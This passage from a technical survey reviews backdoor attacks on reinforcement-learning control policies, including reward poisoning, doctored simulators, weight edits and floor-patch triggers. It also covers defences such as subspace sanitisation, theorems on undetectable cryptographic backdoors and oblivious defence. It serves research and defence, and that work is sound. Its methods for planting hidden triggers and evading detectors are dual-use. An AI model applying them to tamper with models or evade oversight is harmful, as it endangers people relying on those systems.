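The first term is 1 if the policy takes the target action and 0 otherwise. V(s′) is the value of the next state under the current policy. When the learner evaluates an action, it adds the discounted future value γV(s′) to the reward, which cancels the attacker's second term. The result is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, so the 99 points that the car loses by leaving the road no longer affect the choice.

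The attacker also adjusts the reward for the step that leads into a triggered state, subtracting that state's value and adding the value it would have had without the trigger. As a result, seeking or avoiding triggers does not increase the policy's return.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal in this altered process if and only if it always takes the target action in triggered states and is optimal for the original task in all other states. The victim's algorithm searches for the optimal policy, so a better algorithm produces a more reliable backdoor.

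The proof assumes that triggered observations never occur in the clean task, so a network can respond to them separately. The shared-policy problem that makes the planning attack hard therefore does not arise here.

In practice the attacker doesn't know the value function V, so SleeperNets estimates each state's value after an episode ends, using the discounted rewards that followed that state. This requires control of the victim's training process.

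The tests covered two Atari games, a driving game, a highway merge, a small robot car and a Bitcoin trading task. In all six, the attack success rate was 100% and the average clean score was at least 96.5%. The attacker stopped poisoning whenever the backdoor was already working perfectly, so the poisoning rate could be very low, falling to 0.001% in Breakout. The clean scores are less certain than the success rates. The lowest, 96.5% for the robot car, has a standard deviation of 25.4 points over three training runs.

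The altered rewards may also reveal the attack. If the car ignores the trigger, the attacker has to record a reward of about −99 in a task where the reward is normally 1 per step. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who scans for outliers could find such values.

### Backdoors within the normal range of rewards

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) say in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that earlier attacks stop working if the victim rejects rewards outside the task's normal range. Their attack, Q-Incept, edits the record of the policy's observations and actions. It finds actions that led to high returns, inserts the trigger into the observations that came before them, and replaces the actions with the target action.

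For example, suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian and then earns a high return. The attacker adds the trigger to the record and replaces braking with acceleration, but leaves the high return unchanged. With enough such records, the learning algorithm associates accelerating in the presence of the trigger with a high return. Each individual reward looks normal because the task could have produced it.

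In their study of doctored simulators, Rathbun and colleagues later tested Q-Incept for comparison on four Atari games with a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Its attack success rate was between 99.2% and 100%. The clean score was close to or above that of an unpoisoned policy in three games, but only 73% of the unpoisoned policy's score in Pacman, where results varied widely between training runs.

### A simulator that punishes disobedience

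A simulator often has no access to rewards, because the victim's own code calculates them from the simulated states. The simulator study shows that an attacker does not need this access. Its attack, Daze, occasionally adds the trigger to the observation sent to the learner. If the learner responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out, but returns the true observation and continues the episode. If the learner responds with any other action, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps instead of the learner's choices.

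Random actions earn low reward under the victim's own reward function in almost any task worth training for, so they serve as the punishment. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if random behaviour is never optimal, every optimal policy in the doctored simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and is also optimal in the clean task.

With 1% poisoning, Daze achieved attack success rates between 92.4% and 98.5% on three simulated robots (Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher), and clean returns were at least 94% of normal. A version of SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions had a success rate of at most 7.5% on the same robots, despite having control of the rewards. The trigger was an artificial flag appended to the robot's sensor readings, so these tests show that the training method works but don't show that an attacker could present the trigger to a real machine. On four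 Atari games, with 0.3% poisoning and a checkerboard in the corner of the image as the trigger, Daze's success rate was between 97.6% and 99.9%.

Two further tasks used depth cameras: the intersection crossing described earlier, and one in which a Fetch robot carries a ball to a table. The attack succeeded in 92.3% and 93.2% of cases, respectively. These figures come from simulation, although the results table lists the tasks under "real world". The evidence from physical robots consists of demonstrations, which show the collision at the intersection and the Fetch robot turning sharply, crashing and dropping the ball when the trigger is present.

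Daze changes the dynamics during training, but its trigger is a change to what the robot sees. Once the robot is running, its motors and surroundings behave normally, so a run-time monitor that checks transition probabilities state by state would find nothing wrong. Checking during training is more promising, because the simulator then sometimes carries out actions the learner did not choose. But the victim would need to know how the untampered simulator behaves, and engineers often randomise a simulator's behaviour to make policies more robust.

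### Poisoned data sets

In offline reinforcement learning, the victim trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without interacting with the environment. An attacker who can edit this data needs no access to the training process. However, offline algorithms are conservative, which makes the attack harder. CQL, a widely used one, lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data, which also makes crude poisoning less effective.

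Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed the attack in *CS-GBA* around this caution. They alter the 5% of records where a separately trained model's value predictions are furthest off, because these have the most influence on learning. The trigger sets one sensor reading to a high but possible value and leaves related readings unchanged, so each reading looks normal by itself and only the combination is odd. The altered records pair the trigger with a harmful action close to one in the original data, and give that action a high reward.

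They report returns, not forced actions. The table shows the results for three simulated robots trained with CQL.

| Robot | No trigger | Trigger every 20 steps | Trigger every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,430 | 3,166 | 452 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,726 | 3,669 | 2,873 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 1,377 | 33 |

Doubling the frequency of the trigger increased the loss for Walker2d from 8% to 87%, probably because a walking robot can recover from one bad step if it has enough time before the next. The choice of records also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned a random 5% of them, Walker2d's return was still 2,972 with the trigger every 10 steps. Poisoning more data made the attack easier to notice, as Hopper's clean return fell to 937 when 10% was poisoned.

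These comparisons are all between poisoned policies, so they don't show how well an unpoisoned policy would perform with a false sensor reading every 10 steps. The grid experiment by Wei and colleagues showed that much of the damage can come from fragility that policies have even without a backdoor, and the same may be true here.

### Finished models

An attacker can also plant a backdoor after training. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this to models that predict the next action from a sequence of recent states, actions and desired future rewards. Such models learn by imitating recorded actions, so changing the rewards in the data has almost no effect on the backdoor.

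TrojanTO fine-tunes a trained model using 0.3% as many trajectories as a full data set. It alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the network. This is a neural counterpart of the joint search over policy and trigger, except that TrojanTO's trigger is a false observation. One term in the network's loss penalises the distance between its action under the trigger and the target action, and another preserves its behaviour when the trigger is absent. When Dai and colleagues optimised the trigger first and then the network, instead of alternating, the average success rate fell from 71.9% to 50.7%.

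That average covers six simulated tasks and three kinds of model, with an average clean score of 91.4%. Success was 100% for one model on HalfCheetah but 29.6% for another on a maze task. It also depended on the target action. In a preliminary test, extreme actions, with every motor at its limit, worked at least 99% of the time, while an action in the middle of the range worked between 11% and 78% of the time. Studies that test only extreme targets may therefore overstate how precisely an attacker can control a robot.

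*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes InfrectroRL, an attack that needs no training data. It edits the weights of a trained network so that one neuron in each layer becomes part of a switch. The switch stays off for ordinary images, but when the trigger appears, the signal grows from layer to layer until it dominates the output. The edit takes minutes on a graphics processor.

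Across six Atari games, the policies took the target action in at least 99.25% of triggered steps and kept 85% to 100% of the clean score. The attack reduces clean performance because the neurons in the switch no longer serve their original function. Vyas and colleagues prove a bound on this loss for a simplified network, and the bound is smaller when the connections removed by the edit were already weak.

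The other attack, TrojanentRL, is hidden in the training software's buffer, which stores the policy's recent experience. Retraining normally weakens a backdoor, but here every retrained policy acquires it again as long as the victim keeps using the same buffer. Success rates were less consistent, ranging from 23% to 100% across the same six games.

### Triggers carried by the environment

Many of these experiments assume that the attacker can rewrite pixels or sensor readings inside a running machine. An attacker with that access could often send false commands to the motors instead. A trigger is more useful to the attacker if the machine's sensors can pick it up without being tampered with.

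*PolicyGuard* (2026) separates triggers that the attacker stamps onto the observation from those that arise from another agent's actions. The second kind suits road traffic. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the paths of other vehicles as the trigger. In its example, the victim's car suddenly turns left when two cars overtake it at the same time, one on each side. Neither car has to touch the victim's car or drive aggressively.

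The attacker describes the required movement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this car enters that area between seconds 3 and 5". A program then varies the starting positions and speeds of simulated cars until their paths satisfy the description. The attacker adds the resulting scenes to the victim's training data, paired with a dangerous action and an altered reward.

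The first poisoned policies were too sensitive, and a single overtaking car could activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues therefore added similar training scenes in which the victim's car drives correctly, so that the policy learns to distinguish the exact trigger from similar movements. They tested the attack in a driving simulator on five kinds of offline-trained policy, with six combinations of trigger and target action. The trigger is in-distribution, meaning that real traffic could produce the same movement by chance. The backdoor can therefore activate without an attacker, and a long enough test drive might reveal it.

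An attacker who controls one agent in a group may use it to trigger backdoors in the others. Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2026), in *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*, consider agents that cannot always see each other, so many of the controlled agent's actions go unnoticed. To train a trigger policy that needs only a few actions, the researchers reward the controlled agent for actions that change what the others observe. They then train the other agents to fail on the changed observations.

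This attack resembles the trigger policy in the planning work because it also chooses its disturbances step by step. But it acts through the victims' observations, and it trains the victims after the trigger policy, while the planning method improves both together.

### A floor patch for a small robot

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* gives the most detailed figures from hardware experiments. It uses a TurtleBot3 that navigates around obstacles with a camera and a laser scanner. The attacker places a printed patch on the floor, which changes the camera image but not the laser readings. The aim is to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop.

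During training in simulation, the attacker poisons the 5% of steps with the most influence on learning, using many versions of the patch, produced by an image generator and varied in size, angle and brightness. The attacker then prints one version.

| Attack | Reached the goal without the patch | Showed the target behaviour with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | not tested |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
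| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| The new attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets succeeded in all of its own simulated tests but in about a fifth of these trials. Variation in the trigger explains much of the difference. When the new attack used a single fixed patch in training, its success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. Raising the poisoning rate to 15% increased the attack's success rate to 89.4% but lowered the clean success rate to 81.6%.

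If each figure came from 100 trials, the margin of error on 83.5% would be about 7 points. The difference from the older attacks would exceed that margin, but the 2-point loss in clean performance could easily be due to chance. Testing the unpoisoned robot with the patch in view would also have helped, since it sometimes drives straight ahead or turns left even without a backdoor.

### Forced actions and total damage

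*UNIDOOR* (2025) gives a typical definition of the attacker's goal. When the trigger is present, a policy that chooses from a list of actions should be most likely to choose the target action, and a policy with continuous actions, such as motor forces, should produce an output as close to the target as possible. Successes are easy to count under this definition, but Cui and colleagues argue that the count is not enough by itself in control tasks, because the harm depends on the rewards that the policy loses later.

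In Space Invaders experiments by Vyas and colleagues, the edited network took the target action in 100% of triggered steps, and its return fell by 73%. The network trained with the tampered component took the target action in only 23% of triggered steps, yet its return fell by 78%. The game normally has six actions, so random play would produce the target action about 17% of the time. Most of the second network's loss must therefore have come from generally bad play rather than from the attacker's chosen action.

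The planning work maximises the attacker's total reward. This total can measure the damage, or it can be a discounted count of forced actions if the attacker earns 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. It can also represent aims that neither measure captures, such as reaching a particular place.

*Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) describes an early neural experiment in which an agent crosses a grid but sees only a small window of it. At the twelfth step, a patch appears in that window for a single step, and the agent abandons its normal destination for one the attacker chose. The agent must remember the patch to keep heading there. Wei and colleagues leave policies with memory out of their search, but this experiment shows that a trained network can carry a backdoor that relies on memory. TrojanTO produces a shorter-lived version, in which a single trigger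 makes a model repeat the target action for up to 15 steps.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare even when they measure the same thing. When Cui and colleagues tested TrojDRL on Breakout, the poisoned policy took the target action in 27% of triggered states, about the rate expected from random play with four actions. In *SleeperNets*, a weaker version of the same attack reached 99.8% on the same game. Settings such as the poisoning rate and the victim's learning algorithm evidently affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does.

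The reported results for TrojDRL may also contain a copying error. Vyas and colleagues list the same clean scores for it as Cui and colleagues do in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders, to two decimal places, but the losses under the trigger differ by exactly 50, 70 and 40 percentage points. If the larger figures are wrong, TrojDRL was a much weaker baseline than the newer paper's table suggests.

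None of these experiments optimises a policy and a dynamics trigger together, so they give no direct evidence that the planning results from a five-state problem and a six-by-six grid carry over to large systems.

### How much access the attacks assume

The studies differ most in what the attacker can modify. The clean scores in the table are percentages of an unpoisoned policy's score, capped at 100%.

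| Attack | What the attacker controls | Tasks | Poisoning rate | Clean score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | Training steps, plus a simulator of the task | 4 Atari games | 0.002–0.003% | 94–100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | Training server | 6 simulated tasks | below 0.05% | 96.5–100% | 100% |
| Q-Incept | Training records | 4 Atari games | 0.3% | 73–100% | 99–100% |
| Daze | Simulator | 3 simulated robots | 1% | 94–100% | 92–98.5% |
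| TrojanTO | Finished model and a few trajectories | 6 simulated tasks | 0.3% of trajectories | 91% on average | 72% on average |
| InfrectroRL | Finished model | 6 Atari games | none | 85–100% | 99–100% |
| Floor patch | Training of the policy | TurtleBot3 | 5% | 98% | 83.5% |

An attacker using SleeperNets needs access to the victim's training server. Rathbun and colleagues defend this assumption by citing a Verizon report that counted 5,175 breaches in 2024. But that count covers breaches of all kinds, so it doesn't show that intruders often reach a reinforcement learning system. An intruder who did reach one could instead wait for training to finish and edit the weights, which takes less effort.

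Some attacks need more access than their descriptions suggest. The TurtleBot3 study describes an attacker who can only alter a small share of the training data, but its algorithm also adds a term to the training objective that pulls the policy toward the target behaviour. Someone who only supplies data could not change the objective.

Chen and colleagues imagine a dishonest annotation company, and point out that well-known driving data sets relied on outside annotators. Scale AI labelled data for nuScenes and PandaSet, and BDD100K used Amazon Mechanical Turk. But the attack requires adding new scenes and changing the recorded steering and rewards, and an annotator who marks the positions of cars cannot normally do either.

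Editing a finished model requires the least access to the victim, because the attacker can download a public model, alter it and upload it under a similar name. The attacker must still get someone to use the copy.

Vyas and colleagues cite real incidents to show that such supply-chain attacks are feasible. In one, a malicious package replaced a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. In another, a hidden flaw in widely used software let outsiders run their own code. They also cite a weakness that let attackers take over the old names of renamed projects on Hugging Face. These cases show that attackers can get tampered files onto developers' machines, but none involved a backdoor in a control policy.

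## What can be proved about removing or detecting a backdoor

A user who doubts a policy but cannot retrain it can still filter its inputs so that a trigger cannot reach the policy. This is called sanitisation, and it leaves the policy unchanged. Bharti and colleagues prove that a simple filter of this kind works against a limited class of observation triggers.

### Projecting onto a safe subspace

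The filter treats a state as a list of D numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. It keeps the combinations of these numbers that change constantly while the policy runs and deletes those that hardly change.

To find the safe subspace E, the user runs the policy in a trigger-free environment for n episodes, takes one state from each, and calculates the covariance matrix Σ of these states, which records how their coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions in the state space, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the variance along it. The m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span E. The user then projects every observation onto E, which deletes its components in the other D − m directions, and gives the result to the policy.

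In the toy example where every normal state lies on a line, E is that line. The attacker lifts the perceived state off the line, and the projection returns it to where it was.

In the theorem, the attacker can choose a new trigger at every step, using everything that has happened so far. But each trigger must lie entirely in the directions that the projection deletes, and the triggered observations must have an average length of at most B. The policy must also be L-Lipschitz, meaning that for two observations a distance x apart, its action probabilities differ by at most Lx in total.

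### Why the projection cancels the trigger

Projection is linear, so projecting a sum gives the sum of the projections. For a true state s and a trigger f that lies outside E,

Proj(s + f) = Proj(s) + Proj(f) = Proj(s)

With the exact safe subspace, the sanitised policy therefore behaves identically with and without the trigger. The user still loses some value, because the projection also alters clean states and because the user can only estimate E. Bharti and colleagues bound the total loss by

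V∗ − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λₘ₊₁ + … + λ_D) + e

Here V∗ is the best achievable value and V is the value of the sanitised policy under the trigger.

The term with the square root is the approximation error. Clean states vary a little in the deleted directions, and the square root is the typical distance by which the projection moves them. Multiplying by L gives the largest resulting change in the action probabilities. A wrong action can reduce future reward by up to 1/(1 − γ), and summing this loss over all steps contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). More data cannot reduce this error, but it is zero if clean states never vary in the deleted directions.

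The estimation error e arises because an estimated subspace is slightly tilted, which lets part of the trigger through. To keep it below a chosen e with probability 1 − p, it is enough to have

n ≥ C m B² L² K⁴ ‖Σ‖² (D + log(2/p)) / (g² (1 − γ)⁴ e²)

C is a constant, K measures how often extreme states occur, ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, and g is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue the user keeps and the largest one the user deletes. If the gap is small, the user needs many samples to tell safe directions from unsafe ones.

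The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's value is at most 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the approximation error is 10,000. If L is 1, this error stays below 1 point only if the deleted directions have a total variance below 10⁻⁸. The factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ in the sample size is 100 million. L must also be large if the trigger is small. Switching from one action to another with certainty changes the action probabilities by 2 in total, so a trigger of length x requires L to be at least 2/x.

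### Boxing and Breakout

The experiments needed far less data than the theorem requires. Bharti and colleagues trained backdoor policies for two Atari games and then sanitised them. In Boxing, the state is 32 numbers from the game's memory, and the trigger sets one of them to 255, though it is always zero in clean play. The boxer then walks up to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back. In Breakout, the state is four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and the trigger is a 6 × 6 patch near the top left. The paddle stops moving when the patch appears.

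The safe subspace had 24 dimensions in Boxing and about 20,000 in Breakout. With enough clean samples, the sanitised policy scored as well with the trigger present as the original policy did without it. Each result averages four trials of five games.

The tests went up to 24 clean samples in Boxing and 36,864 in Breakout. This difference is expected, since n states can span at most n directions of variation. Each sample came from a separate game, so protecting Breakout took tens of thousands of clean games, which is a lot for a user who is assumed to lack resources. Bharti and colleagues also found that about twice as many samples are enough if several come from the same game.

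The user must also choose m, the number of directions to keep, small enough to exclude the trigger but large enough to preserve the information the policy needs. Bharti and colleagues chose it by looking for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues, which was easy to see in both games.

### A missing tile in Breakout

An attacker can avoid the filter by placing the trigger inside the safe subspace. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, did this in Breakout with a trigger that looks like a missing tile in the wall. The trigger is in-distribution because the image resembles ordinary play, even though the game's mechanics make that particular gap practically impossible.

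The projection removed a simple white square, as before, but failed against the missing tile at every sample size tested. Changing the number of dimensions never restored performance, though using more than 25,000 helped slightly.

Tiles disappear throughout a normal game, so the pixels in the wall vary a lot and the projection has to keep them. A covariance matrix shows which directions vary, but it doesn't identify every combination of values that never occurs. Suppose a robot's two readings are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often in clean running. Both directions have a variance of ½, so the safe subspace is the whole plane. The filter therefore leaves the observation (1, 1) unchanged, even though it never occurs in clean running.

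Vyas and colleagues also report that sanitisation took several days, longer than training the agent. The calculation requires roughly D³ operations once (about 22 trillion in Breakout) and D² at every step (about 800 million). A modern computer can do that much arithmetic fairly quickly, so collecting the clean games may account for much of the time.

### Reuse in radio networks

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) apply the projection to Open RAN, a mobile network design that lets operators install control programs from outside vendors. Their policy takes as input eight measurements, such as bit rates and signal strength, over 20 time steps, so D is 160. It chooses between a nominal action and a harmful one. They estimate a 20-dimensional safe subspace from 2,048 clean states and adapt four attacks: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept.

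The main test used triggers with the part inside the safe subspace removed, so the theorem's assumption held by construction. Sanitisation then restored 100% of the lost return and cut the attack success rate by at least 99.5%.

The task makes this result less impressive. It uses recorded data, and its reward includes a fixed penalty for each harmful action. With a penalty of 0.12, fifty harmful actions in a row reduce the return by 4.74 after discounting. The return under attack was −4.91 with this penalty and −0.16 without it, so almost all the measured damage comes from the penalty. The nominal action is also always the right one, so a filter that replaced every observation with the average observation might have done just as well. That would explain why eight clean states were enough in one test, although eight states cannot determine 20 directions.

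The more informative test left the triggers whole. The table gives the length of each trigger's component outside and inside the safe subspace, as a percentage of the trigger's full length. (The two don't add up to 100% because perpendicular lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem.)

| Attack | Outside, so deleted | Inside, so still present | Lost return restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
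| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |

Sanitisation can remove a component two thirds as long as the trigger and still leave most of the trigger's length, and the policy usually responds to what remains. Uddin and colleagues conclude that sanitisation works or fails depending on the share of the trigger that lies outside the subspace E. Four attacks fit that conclusion, but a user cannot measure this share before seeing the trigger, and an attacker who can run the same policy can estimate E and design a trigger that stays inside it.

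Clean calibration data also matters. When a tenth of the calibration data contained the whole BadRL trigger, the restored return fell from 99.9% to zero, because the trigger's direction varied enough in that data to count as safe.

Uddin and colleagues got much better results with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an observation and then reconstructs it. Trained only on clean data, it restored between 94.7% and 100% of the lost return for the whole triggers. An autoencoder can learn which readings occur together, which a linear projection cannot, but it provides no bound on the remaining loss.

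### A trigger split among several attackers

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) extends subspace triggers to agents that share policies. The attack divides the directions outside E among several attackers, each of which hides one fragment of the backdoor in its own policy. When the agents average their policies, the result contains the whole backdoor, though a tester who examines one policy at a time sees only a fragment.

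The projection deletes every fragment of a split trigger, because they all lie outside E. Splitting the trigger does, however, make inspection harder for a group that accepts or rejects each policy separately.

### Why filtering observations does not stop a dynamics trigger

A dynamics trigger leaves the policy's observations true, so the projection has no false component to delete.

Besides linear projection, this rules out any filter that does not change the states clean running could reach. A triggered run starts in a normal state, so the filter does nothing and the policy picks its usual action. The trigger that Wei and colleagues study can use only transitions that were already possible, so clean running could also reach the next state, and the filter leaves it unchanged too. The same holds at every later step, so the filtered policy has exactly the same value under the trigger as the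 unfiltered one.

On the six-by-six grid, for example, the robot's state is a row and a column. Both vary during normal operation, so the safe subspace is the whole plane and the projection changes nothing. The backdoor policy's value under the trigger stays at 1.27.

A filter that alters some clean states can make an attack more harmful. Suppose one sensor reads 1 next to a trap and 0 everywhere else, and the robot spends a thousandth of its time next to the trap. The reading's variance is about 0.001, so a filter that keeps only directions with higher variance will delete it. If a trigger then often brings the robot near the trap, the policy can no longer tell that the trap is there. A user worried about dynamics triggers needs a monitor that checks transitions, or a worst-case evaluation of the policy.

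### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

A user might prefer to detect a backdoor and throw the policy away. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that detection can be impossible for classifiers. In its setting, the attacker trains the classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

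A backdoor is undetectable to a given kind of tester if no efficient tester of that kind can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A black-box tester can only try inputs of its choice and see the model's outputs. A white-box tester also has the architecture, weights and training data.

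The black-box construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker treats one part of the input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. The model runs the ordinary classifier and also checks the signature. It gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and the classifier's answer otherwise.

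If one in 2¹²⁸ candidate signatures is valid, random testing at a billion inputs a second would take about 10²² years to find one. A faster search would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Even seeing several triggered inputs doesn't help a tester produce a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

Someone who reads the model's code could notice the signature check. To hide a backdoor from a white-box tester, they use a network with one hidden layer of random features:

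h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker uses a secret direction k and draws vectors that look random but for which gᵢ·k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Distinguishing these vectors from random ones would require solving lattice problems that some modern encryption relies on.

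Anyone who sees one input before and after the trigger is added can subtract the first from the second to get k, so this backdoor is replicable. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version with no explicit trigger check in its code.

### Extensions to deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) constructs a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, for any training method. This assumes that honest trainers also obfuscate their networks before releasing them, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its workings are unintelligible, and it can hide a signature check. The construction is theoretical because the kind of obfuscation it needs is far too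 slow for practical use.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that few honestly trained networks contain obfuscated programs. They also report that someone without the key to the random-feature backdoor of 2022 can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively, so the tampering, though still undetectable, gives the attacker no special power.

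One construction backdoors deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The clean and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which one it was given. A secret key lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. This might make a control policy respond to a dangerous situation as if it were safe, though the required change to the input may not correspond to anything a sensor could detect.

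*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) brings the theory closer to ordinary practice by hiding small changes in the weights of standard image classifiers. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A user with a clean model for comparison might notice the larger losses. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, three existing detectors averaged only 0.12.

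### What carries over to control

These theorems concern classifiers, but a policy that picks from a list of actions is also a classifier, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. An attacker can therefore add the signature check to it. The backdoored policy then behaves identically to the original until an observation contains a valid signature. If the environment can be simulated efficiently, an efficient test likely to produce such an observation would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. So the two policies have practically the same value in testing, however many efficient tests the user runs.

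This is consistent with the projection theorem, whose assumptions exclude such a trigger. The last digits of pixel values normally fluctuate, so a signature written there lies largely inside the safe subspace. The policy's output also changes abruptly when the signature becomes valid, which makes L very large.

The attack is harder to carry out on a physical machine. A printed patch cannot set the last digits of a camera's pixel values, so the attacker would probably need access to the data between the camera and the policy. Error-correcting codes could make the signature tolerate some noise. White-box undetectability is even harder to extend to control policies, because the proofs cover networks with random or obfuscated parts, and every part of most control policies is trained.

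Few of the backdoors researchers have planted in control policies have this kind of protection. InfrectroRL edits a network's weights by hand, and Vyas and colleagues describe their bound on the resulting loss of performance as a guarantee about detectability. But the bound applies only to a tester who looks at scores, and it doesn't rule out someone finding the edited connections.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes a more fundamental limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. Such a backdoor works only if the training algorithm learns from examples how to recognise triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same algorithm and learn to recognise them too. If the triggers are too hard to learn to recognise, the attacker can't install the backdoor by poisoning either.

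The argument should also apply to reward poisoning in which the altered rewards depend on whether the trigger is present. Kaneko extends it to poisoned preference data, which developers use to train a reward model and then a language model's policy. However, the proof assumes independent samples, and a robot's training observations depend on its own actions. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which are rarely available before the first attack.

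### Large networks and small tables

All these hiding places require a model that can compute something complicated. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) makes this precise for an attacker whose backdoor must work on a randomly chosen trigger. It shows that defence is exactly as hard as learning when computing power is unlimited. When computing power is limited, defence is easier than learning for some kinds of function, but impossible for kinds rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

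At the other extreme, the policy on the six-by-six grid is a small table of 36 rows of four action probabilities, and a tester can read all 144 numbers. The table is too small to contain a signature check, and it accepts only the 36 states as input.

The policy can still be fragile, like the one that always takes the risky route, but the table is small enough for the user to calculate the policy's robust value.

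### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can be impossible, it makes sense to treat every untrusted model as if it had a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Their method builds on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo N but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, y − u, and the sum of the two results. Each computation fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupts the answer for one particular pair gains nothing, because the user never submits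 that pair.

Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar when the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the output for an input x, they pick two random points on a straight line with x, query the model at both, and extrapolate linearly from the two outputs to x. They repeat this and take the median of the estimates. They choose the points so that each, taken alone, looks like a typical input. A model that is accurate on typical inputs is therefore accurate at most of these points, whatever it outputs at x.

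Randomised smoothing, a more common defence, averages the model's answers at points close to an input x. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) proves that this works if the trigger changes the input by much less than the smoothing radius. But an attacker who knows the radius can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers at all the points near x.

In n dimensions, the line method's error at x can be about n times the error at typical points. When the noise in the correct outputs is harmless, an improved version reduces this factor to about n⁰·⁹, or from 1,000 to about 500 in a thousand dimensions. Similar methods exist for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every distribution of data.

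In some classical control problems, the best action is a linear function of the state, so the line method might suit them. The method would remove a planted response to a false observation, but the policy would still act on that observation as a policy without a backdoor would. For a policy that drives from camera images, there is no reason to expect the correct action to be close to a linear function of the pixels.

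Another option is verified training, in which the trainer proves to the user, step by step, that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers, because the random-feature backdoor tampers only with those. But a policy trained honestly in a doctored simulator would pass this check and still contain a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues aim to replace the attacker's choice among accurate models with a choice the attacker cannot influence. Unlike an input filter, this could reduce the harm from a dynamics trigger, because it changes the policy. On the grid, the robot might then score about 7.67 under the trigger, as an optimal policy did, instead of 1.27. For a small table, the user can achieve this by solving the MDP again. For a large network, the existing proofs do not apply directly, because they assume a fixed distribution of inputs, while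 the states a policy visits depend on its actions.

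## How detectors fared when tried on trained policies

Existing proofs cover few of the neural-network policies that people download, so most evidence on detecting backdoors in them comes from experiments. Some detectors inspect a policy before deployment, while others monitor it as it runs and raise an alarm when the trigger appears. Both kinds can raise false alarms, and an attacker who knows the detection method can try to design a backdoor that evades it.

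### Training an opponent to find the trigger

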